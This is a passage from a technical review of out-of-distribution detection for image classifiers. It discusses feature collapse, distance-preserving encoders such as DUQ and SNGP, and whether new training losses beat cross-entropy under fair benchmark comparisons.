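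Peng and colleagues also prove that the probability of a detection error approaches zero as ID features collapse. Their proof assumes that the average scores of ID and OOD inputs stay a fixed distance apart while the ID spread shrinks to zero. In the notation above, a goes to zero but b doesn't. If the encoder shrinks the outliers' displacements just as much, the conclusion no longer follows.

### Feature collapse

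Feature collapse, where the encoder maps different inputs to nearly the same feature, is the worst case for a distance-based detector. Unlike neural collapse, it can affect images outside the training set, so an OOD image can land on the mean of a known class. Ray instead uses the term for features whose variance lies mostly along one direction.

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂). In class 1, x₁ is close to 1, and in class 2 it is close to −1. In both classes, x₂ is random with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. An outlier is at (1, 5). All three encoders below give the outlier the same class probabilities when the last layer has the weight vectors (2, 0) and (−2, 0).

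| Encoder | Feature of the outlier | Euclidean distance to the mean of class 1 | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = (x₁, x₂) | (1, 5) | 5 | 25 |
| f(x) = (x₁, 0.01x₂) | (1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 25 |
| f(x) = (x₁, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The second encoder only stretches the space, so refitting the covariance matrix recovers the original distance. The third encoder deletes x₂, which leaves a covariance matrix that isn't invertible. Adding a small number to each variance makes it invertible but doesn't help detect the outlier, which is exactly at the class mean and so has a smaller distance than almost any real member of the class. No other score based on this feature can distinguish the outlier from an ID input at the class mean.

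Tightening the classes can't restore the lost coordinate, but a detector could look for it in an earlier layer. This may help explain why Gul and colleagues got better results by combining layers. Similarly, when Ray removed the earlier of his two feature stages, AUROC fell from 91.6% to 89.9% on SVHN but barely changed on CIFAR-100. This fits his suggestion that earlier layers retain information about texture, although each result comes from a single run.

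### Making the encoder preserve distances

Another approach is to prevent feature collapse during training. We can require that different inputs have different features by imposing a two-sided Lipschitz condition:

$$L_1\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for all inputs x and x′, where L₂ ≥ L₁ > 0. The upper limit makes the encoder smooth, so that a slight change to an image can't move its feature far. The lower limit makes it sensitive, so that clearly different images can't share a feature. In the table, the third encoder violates the lower limit for every positive L₁. The second satisfies it with L₁ = 0.01, but this only guarantees that the outlier is at least 0.05 from the class mean.

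This condition conflicts with complete compactness because it prevents distinct training images of the same class from all collapsing to their class mean. If two such images are 10 units apart in pixel space and L₁ is 0.1, their features must be at least 1 unit apart.

The lower limit also can't hold for all possible images when the feature has fewer entries than the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a ResNet-18 turns them into 512. Any continuous function that does this maps some different images to the same feature. At best, the lower limit holds on a smaller set, such as realistic photographs, and an outlier may lie outside that set.

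### DUQ

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) use a gradient penalty to encourage sensitivity in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), gives each class a centroid e_c and a learned matrix W_c. It measures how close an input is to each class by

$$K_c(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c f(x)-e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

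where n is the number of entries in a centroid and σ sets the length scale. K_c is 1 at the centroid and approaches 0 far away. Unlike softmax probabilities, these values don't have to add up to 1, so an input can have a low value for every class. The OOD score is the largest K_c with its sign reversed.

Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, raising K_c for the correct class and lowering it for the others. The centroids are running averages of the features after multiplication by W_c. The loss also includes the penalty

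$$\lambda\left(\Big\lVert\nabla_x\sum_c K_c(x)\Big\rVert^2-1\right)^2$$

which is lowest when the gradient with respect to the input has a length of 1. It penalises both excessive and insufficient sensitivity. At a centroid the gradient of that class's K_c is zero, so the penalty also discourages features from settling exactly on their centroids.

But the penalty doesn't enforce the lower Lipschitz limit. A gradient can have length 1 even when the output responds to only one input direction. In the two-dimensional example, an encoder that deletes x₂ can satisfy the penalty at a training point by responding to x₁ alone. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues calculate the penalty only on training images, so it doesn't directly control the encoder near outliers.

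DUQ reached an AUROC of 95.5% when trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, and tested with handwritten digits as the OOD data. A softmax network with the same architecture reached 84.3%, and an ensemble of five such networks reached 86.1%. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD data, DUQ and the ensemble both reached about 93%. Both tests use far-OOD data.

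DUQ needs only one network at test time, but training is slower because the optimiser has to differentiate a gradient. DUQ also has one matrix W_c per class, so its parameter count grows with the number of classes. If features and centroids both have 512 entries, each matrix has 262,144 parameters. Ten classes need 2.6 million parameters and 1,000 classes need 262 million, which is more than 20 times as many as a ResNet-18 has.

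### SNGP

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) instead limit the network's layers directly, in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. Their method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), relies on the shortcut connections of a ResNet. A residual block computes h(x) = x + g(x), where g is a small stack of layers. If g never lengthens the difference between two inputs by more than a factor α < 1, the triangle inequality gives

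$$(1-\alpha)\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The shortcut carries the full difference between the inputs, and g's output can't differ enough between them to cancel it. To enforce the limit, spectral normalisation estimates the largest factor by which each weight matrix can lengthen a vector, and scales the matrix down if this factor is too large. This adds much less computation than DUQ's gradient penalty.

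The guarantee weakens with depth because the limits multiply. With α = 0.5 and eight blocks, the lower limit is 0.5⁸, or about 0.004, and the upper limit is about 26. Ordinary ResNets also contain blocks that reduce resolution, and the shortcuts in those blocks discard information. In their image experiments, Liu, Lin and colleagues set the limit on each layer above 1, so the proof no longer guarantees a positive lower limit. With that setting, spectral normalisation makes the network more likely to preserve distances but doesn't guarantee that it will.

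Even an encoder that preserves distances needs an output layer that uses them, since a linear layer can still become more confident as a feature moves away from the data. SNGP replaces it with an approximate Gaussian process, which compares features by

$$k(f,f')=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert f-f'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

With ℓ = 1, features one unit apart have a similarity of 0.61, and features three units apart have a similarity of 0.01. Far from all training features, the predicted variance of the logits is high. SNGP divides the logits by a number that grows with this variance, so the class probabilities become more even. An exact Gaussian process would need a table of the similarities between all pairs of training images, which would have 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 images. SNGP avoids this by approximating the similarities with a fixed set of random features.

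Liu, Lin and colleagues tested a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD data. The area under the precision-recall curve was about 84% for an ordinary network. Spectral normalisation alone raised it to about 86%, the Gaussian-process layer alone to 89%, and both together to just over 90%. The output layer therefore contributed more than the constraint on the encoder, although the constraint still helped. Accuracy stayed at about 96%. Each prediction took roughly 1.6 times as long as with the ordinary network, while an ensemble of ten networks took almost ten times as long.

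### Pixel distance and meaning

A more basic objection is that the distance between two images in pixel space is a poor measure of how much their content differs. Suppose a 32 × 32 image with three color channels shows vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, with pixel values of 0 and 1. Shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel changes all 3,072 values and moves the image 55.4 units, though a person would hardly notice. Turning a black patch of 8 × 8 pixels white moves an image only 13.9 units, yet a patch of that size can contain a new object. An encoder that preserved pixel distances would treat the shift as the larger change.

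A useful classifier must ignore some changes to an image, such as small shifts, and stay sensitive to others. Liu, Lin and colleagues acknowledge this by asking for distances that are meaningful for the data, but spectral normalisation starts from distances between images in pixel space. The problem is worst for near-OOD images. A CIFAR-100 photograph of a bottle may be no farther in pixel space from the CIFAR-10 training images than a new photograph of a truck.

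Teacher-guided training uses a pretrained network instead of pixel distances to determine what to preserve. But a network that is sensitive to many visual properties can still do poorly at near-OOD detection. Without fine-tuning, the DINOv2 teacher detected other domains almost perfectly, but its AUROC was only 62.3% on new classes from a familiar domain. Those classes looked much like the training data in most respects, and the few directions in which they differed contributed too little to the total distance.

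## Whether changing the loss helps in fair comparisons

Papers that propose a new loss often report large gains, but many also change something else. CIDER trained for 500 epochs with large batches. Feng and colleagues compared *CASE* with a weak softmax classifier. Masana and colleagues scored their contrastive network by distance and the softmax network by probability. To measure the effect of the loss, a study has to keep everything else the same.

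### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison uses the same network, data augmentation and tuning effort for both losses. The tuning shouldn't use the test outliers, because real outliers aren't known in advance. OpenOOD v1.5 sets aside validation outliers whose classes don't occur among the test outliers. For the CIFAR benchmarks, these are 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes. Other TinyImageNet images serve as near-OOD test data, so the validation outliers still come from the same source as one of the test sets.

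The choice of test images can change which method scores higher. MOS sorts the classes into groups of related ones during training. On ImageNet-1K, its near-OOD AUROC was 72.85%, below the 76.02% of an ordinary network with MSP. Zhang and colleagues then added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the ID test set. The AUROC fell to 66.17% for MOS and to 60.79% for MSP.

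A fair comparison also varies the loss and the score separately. Let R(ℓ, s) be the AUROC of a network trained with loss ℓ and scored by s. If a paper compares a new loss scored by distance with cross-entropy (CE) scored by MSP, the difference it reports is

$$R(\text{new},\text{dist})-R(\text{CE},\text{MSP}) = \big[R(\text{CE},\text{dist})-R(\text{CE},\text{MSP})\big]+\big[R(\text{new},\text{dist})-R(\text{CE},\text{dist})\big]$$

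The first bracket is the effect of the score, which a user can get without retraining, and only the second is the effect of the loss.

### A warning from image retrieval

Unfair comparisons have already been a problem in research on metric learning for image retrieval. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) examined four years of papers that claimed great advances, often more than doubling the performance of methods ten years older. One widely cited paper compared a method using ResNet-50 with methods using GoogleNet, an older network. Even before fine-tuning, the nearest image showed the right bird species 48.7% of the time with ResNet-50 features and 41.1% with GoogleNet features.

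Most of the papers had no validation set and reported the best test-set accuracy reached during training. Many also copied very low figures for the contrastive and triplet losses from earlier papers. Some of these figures seem to come from a 2016 implementation that used only N/2 pairs or N/3 triplets from a batch of N images. In a batch of 32, that would be 16 of the 496 possible pairs.

Musgrave and colleagues retested 13 losses on the same pretrained network, and also tested one of them with its own method for mining pairs. They tuned each loss automatically for 50 rounds, using classes held out from the training data, then trained ten times with the best settings. The table shows how often the nearest image had the right class for some of the losses. The test classes were absent from fine-tuning.

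| Loss | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | | 51.05% | 46.89% | 50.71% |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.13% | 81.78% | 73.12% |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.24% | 79.13% | 72.65% |
| Cosine softmax | 2017 | 65.65% | 83.16% | 75.67% |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.32% | 85.52% | 75.79% |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.50% | 85.44% | 76.20% |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.27% | 84.49% | 76.12% |

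Many papers had claimed relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss. In the retest, the contrastive loss had the highest accuracy on birds, and most newer losses were only a few points better on the other datasets. Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend over the years as relatively flat. CosFace still beat the contrastive loss by 3.7 points on cars, with 95% confidence intervals of less than half a point either way.

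Cosine softmax, a form of cross-entropy, was 2.5 points worse than the contrastive loss on birds but better on cars and products. Comparing pairs of examples therefore had no general advantage over classifying them. These tests measure retrieval, though, not OOD detection.

### Four losses under one protocol

Genç and colleagues made a similar comparison for OOD detection. They trained a ResNet-18 five times with each of four losses on three datasets, using the data splits and test outliers from OpenOOD v1.5. They chose the learning rates and other settings based on classification accuracy on ID validation images.

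Two of the losses were cross-entropy and the triplet loss, with the triplet mining described earlier. The prototype loss used −0.1 times the squared distance to each prototype as a logit, and added a small amount of center loss. For each class, the average precision (AP) loss ranks the images by that class's logit. Then, for each image in the class, it computes the share of images ranked at or above it that belong to the class. If a class has two images and they rank first and third, these shares are 1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83 and the loss is 1 − 0.83 = 0.17.

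Each loss had its own OOD score. The triplet networks used the distance to the nearest training feature, and the AP networks used entropy. For cross-entropy and the prototype loss, Genç and colleagues chose between MSP and entropy on the validation outliers. These are the averages over five runs:

| Training data | Loss | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 94.95% | 88.23% | 90.98% |
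| | Prototype | 95.06% | 87.87% | 91.28% |
| | Triplet | 93.56% | 88.85% | 92.25% |
| | AP | 94.93% | 88.80% | 92.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.10% | 80.94% | 80.46% |
| | Prototype | 78.18% | 79.95% | 79.85% |
| | Triplet | 69.00% | 76.95% | 80.50% |
| | AP | 77.21% | 79.32% | 77.68% |
| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.66% | 83.54% | 91.16% |
| | Prototype | 86.07% | 80.78% | 89.73% |
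| | Triplet | 68.12% | 74.44% | 84.70% |
| | AP | 86.71% | 82.47% | 90.54% |

On CIFAR-10, the triplet loss beat cross-entropy by 0.6 points on near-OOD data and 1.3 points on far-OOD data. Judging by the standard deviations across runs, these leads are about three and four times their standard errors, so they are probably real but small. On ImageNet-200, the triplet loss was 9.1 points worse on near-OOD data, and its classification accuracy was 18.5 points lower. Cross-entropy had the highest AUROC there on both near-OOD and far-OOD data, and Genç and colleagues recommend it as the default for this setting.

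The triplet loss may have performed worse because of its settings. Genç and colleagues fixed the margin at 1. Musgrave and colleagues criticise that value because the best margin in their experiments was usually about 0.1, but they normalised their features. If features can have any length, multiplying them all by √10 multiplies their squared distances by 10, so a margin of 0.1 becomes 1. Like the scale in IsoMax, the margin can then affect training, but it doesn't limit what the network can represent.

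The prototype results are weak evidence about distance-based losses in general, because a softmax classifier that uses squared distances reduces to a linear layer. The center loss had a weight of only 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on the other datasets. The prototype networks therefore had nearly the same kind of classifier as the cross-entropy networks, but a different number of feature dimensions.

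The prototype networks' 2.8-point deficit on ImageNet-200's near-OOD data may be partly due to having too few feature dimensions. They had 128 there, but 200 class means need 199 dimensions to be equally far apart. A ResNet-18 trained with cross-entropy has 512. On the CIFAR datasets, where the prototype networks had enough dimensions, the deficit was at most one point. The study includes neither an unsquared distance, as in IsoMax, nor a loss that confines features to a sphere.

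### Separating the loss from the score

Genç and colleagues acknowledge that their results compare pairs of a loss and a score. They didn't apply the nearest-neighbour score to the cross-entropy networks, but Zhang and colleagues did, with the same architecture and test sets. The two studies' cross-entropy baselines are close, with near-OOD AUROCs within 0.7 points of each other on all three datasets. We can therefore combine them to estimate the two brackets in the equation above. The table shows AUROC differences in percentage points:

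| Training data and outliers | Triplet minus cross-entropy | Due to the score | Due to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | +0.6 | +2.4 | −1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | +1.3 | +2.0 | −0.7 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 0.0 | +1.9 | −1.9 |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | −9.1 | −2.0 | −7.1 |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | −6.5 | +2.0 | −8.5 |

The last column is negative in every row. On CIFAR-10, the triplet loss seems to do better only because of its distance score, which works even better on features from ordinary training.

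The small differences in this column are uncertain. The nearest-neighbour detector in OpenOOD normalises the features and chooses the number of neighbours using validation outliers, while the triplet detector always uses the single nearest neighbour. Some of the apparent effect of the loss may come from these refinements, but they are unlikely to explain the difference of seven or eight points on ImageNet-200, where the triplet network also classified much less accurately.

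### Trained methods in OpenOOD

The OpenOOD results cover some of the losses that Genç and colleagues left out, including Generalized ODIN and CIDER, which confines features to a sphere. Another is LogitNorm, which divides the vector of logits by its length during training, so the network can't lower the loss by making all the logits larger. ASH is a post-hoc method that sets small feature entries to zero before the last layer. The table gives AUROCs for near-OOD data first and far-OOD data second:

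| Training | Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | MSP | 88.03% / 90.73% | 76.02% / 85.23% |
| Cross-entropy | Nearest neighbours | 90.64% / 92.96% | 71.10% / 90.18% |
| Cross-entropy | ASH | 75.27% / 78.49% | 78.17% / 95.74% |
| CIDER | Its own | 90.71% / 94.71% | 68.97% / 92.18% |
| LogitNorm | Its own | 92.33% / 96.74% | 74.62% / 91.54% |
| Generalized ODIN | Its own | 89.12% / 95.51% | 70.77% / 85.51% |

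LogitNorm is good evidence that changing the loss can help. It normally uses MSP as its score, so comparing it with the first row comes close to isolating the effect of the loss. On CIFAR-10 it gained 4.3 points on near-OOD data and 6.0 on far-OOD data. On ImageNet-1K it gained 6.3 points on far-OOD data but lost 1.4 on near-OOD data.

CIDER did less well than its original results suggest. Compared with the second row, which also uses nearest neighbours, it was level on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10 and 2.1 points worse for ImageNet-1K. On far-OOD data, it was about two points better for both. On CIFAR-100, where Ming and colleagues had reported large gains, its far-OOD AUROC was 80.49%, compared with 82.40% for nearest neighbours on the cross-entropy network.

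The test sets may explain part of this. LSUN, which accounted for about half of CIDER's original advantage over supervised contrastive training, isn't in the OpenOOD benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also excluded the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet images published with ODIN, because obvious flaws in those images make detection trivial.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training methods do best on small datasets and post-hoc methods on large ones. NPOS, which trains with artificial outliers in feature space, is an exception on ImageNet-200, where it reached 94.49% on far-OOD data, compared with 93.90% for the post-hoc method ASH.

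The ImageNet-1K comparison was also unequal. Where no published network was available, Zhang and colleagues took one trained with cross-entropy and fine-tuned it with the new method for 30 epochs at a low learning rate, which may not be enough to rearrange the features. They also tuned the settings of post-hoc methods on validation data, but took those of training methods from the original papers where possible. It is therefore uncertain whether new losses help less on large datasets.

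Other parts of training can matter as much as the loss. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each image, raised the near-OOD AUROC of ASH on ImageNet-1K from 78.17% to 82.16%, the best result in the benchmark. On CIFAR-100, training with real outliers gave a near-OOD AUROC of 88.30%, compared with 80.27% for MSP on the ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gain to the similarity between the training outliers and the TinyImageNet test images.

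### Better classifiers as better detectors

A new loss might also improve detection simply by producing a better classifier. To study how accuracy relates to the detection of unknown classes, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained a small network with cross-entropy and with two versions of ARPL, a distance-based method. ARPL learns a "reciprocal point" for each class, which represents everything outside the class, and makes the class more probable the farther a feature lies from that point. Across the methods and datasets, the correlation between accuracy and detection AUROC was 0.95.

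This figure probably exaggerates the connection, because it combines datasets of very different difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and to separate from unknown digits, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. In a comparison of many architectures on ImageNet, which avoids this problem, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar classes. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both.

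Vaze and colleagues explain the connection through calibration. A calibrated classifier is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and they expect more accurate networks to be better calibrated. But calibration only describes inputs from the training distribution. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on photographs of known classes and still classify a photograph of an unfamiliar class with 99% confidence.

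The practical test in "Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?" is more convincing. The paper trains an ordinary cross-entropy classifier for longer, with stronger augmentation and label smoothing, which replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower value. It also uses the largest logit as the score instead of the maximum softmax probability (MSP). This classifier set new records on four of six standard benchmarks. The same training changes also improved ARPL, but the two methods then performed almost equally. Most of ARPL's earlier advantage therefore came from comparing it with a poorly trained baseline.

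The large drops in accuracy in the study by Genç and colleagues fit this pattern, since the triplet loss was worst at both classification and OOD detection on ImageNet-200. Small differences in accuracy are less informative about OOD detection. On CIFAR-100, for example, the prototype loss had the highest accuracy but a lower near-OOD AUROC than cross-entropy.

Accuracy also does not reliably predict how well different architectures detect outliers. Müller and Hein found that a SwinV2 transformer detected them much worse than a less accurate vision transformer. In OpenOOD, two transformers were about five points more accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K but had no clear advantage in detection.

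### The best score depends on the training

Applying one score to every loss can favour the loss that suits that score. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on VGG networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned vision transformers. The VGG networks were trained in three ways, none of which used a metric-learning loss. One used ordinary cross-entropy with an extra output that estimates confidence, and the other two changed the loss so that the network could indicate uncertainty during training.

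They divided the outliers into near, middle and far groups, using distances between the images' features in CLIP, a large pretrained model. On the VGG networks, scores based on logits did best for near outliers. Scores based on class means, decision boundaries and nearest neighbours did relatively better as the outliers got farther away. On the transformers, the best scores often measured how much of a feature lay outside the main directions of the training data. The loss also affected the ranking. With Deep Gamblers, a loss that gives the network an extra option to abstain instead of choosing a class, the Mahalanobis distance was also among the best scores for far outliers.

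The test data included both resized and cropped LSUN images, which is a caveat to these results. But neural collapse is a plausible explanation for the differences between training methods. The class weight vectors were closely aligned with the class means in the VGG networks but much less so in the fine-tuned transformers, where a score that relies on this alignment should therefore work less well.

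Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measures of neural collapse to predict which scores would work for a new network, without using any outliers for that network. They fitted the predictor to the VGG results and tested it on ResNet-18 networks, where it selected about eight of the 22 scores. The average gap between the best score on this shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed choice.

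This overstates how useful the predictor is, because it counts the best of eight scores without giving users a way to find it. Random shortlists of the same size reduced the shortfall by 30% to 61%. Compared with random shortlists, the predictor still reduced the shortfall by 36% for near and middle outliers and 65% for far ones. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the predictor was no better than a random shortlist.

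A fair study could instead test every loss with the same set of scores and report the results for every combination, or use validation outliers to choose a score for each loss. Genç and colleagues chose scores the second way, but only between MSP and entropy, and only for two of their four losses.

### Large pretrained encoders

Many classifiers now start from a large pretrained encoder. The simplest approach, a linear probe, keeps the encoder fixed and trains only a new last layer. Changing this layer's loss doesn't change the features, so the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores stay the same. The loss can affect only scores that use the new layer's outputs or weights, unless training also updates the encoder.

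The loss used for pretraining may still matter. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues compared three vision transformers of the same size: an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet labels, CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. With a linear probe, DINOv2 beat the classifier on near-OOD detection, far-OOD detection and accuracy. CLIP, used without further training, was much better than the classifier at far-OOD detection, but its near-OOD results were mixed. CLIP and DINOv2 had also seen far more images than the classifier, so we can't tell from this comparison how much their losses contributed.

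Pretraining can have a larger effect than the choice among the losses that Genç and colleagues compared. On CIFAR-100, the best and worst of their four losses were only 4.0 points apart on near-OOD data. Ren and colleagues used CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers and found that the Mahalanobis distance scored 19.5 points higher on a fine-tuned vision transformer than on a network trained from scratch, although the architecture changed too.

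Some of this advantage may come from the encoder having already seen the "unknown" classes. Vaze and colleagues found that a vision transformer detected unknown classes better than expected from its accuracy, but its pretraining data included categories from the test outliers. A user can't count on the same advantage for outliers the encoder has never seen.

The teacher-guided training of Yang and colleagues is a more direct test, because it adds a loss term while updating a pretrained encoder. The term raised AUROC by about five points for a ResNet-50 but only about one for DINOv2, which suggests that the loss matters less after extensive pretraining. However, the teacher was also a DINOv2 network, so the DINOv2 student started with similar features and had less to learn from it.

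The training recipe can still change the geometry of large encoders. Müller and Hein compared two vision transformers with the same architecture, both pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. The spread of individual classes deviated from the shared covariance by 0.24 on their scale in DeiT3, compared with 0.05 in the augreg network. The recipes also differ in augmentation and regularisation, so the loss may not be responsible for this difference.

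All these experiments used images. The argument about fixed encoders also applies to text, because it doesn't depend on the kind of input. But we can't infer from the image results how much the choice of loss matters when training also updates a language encoder.
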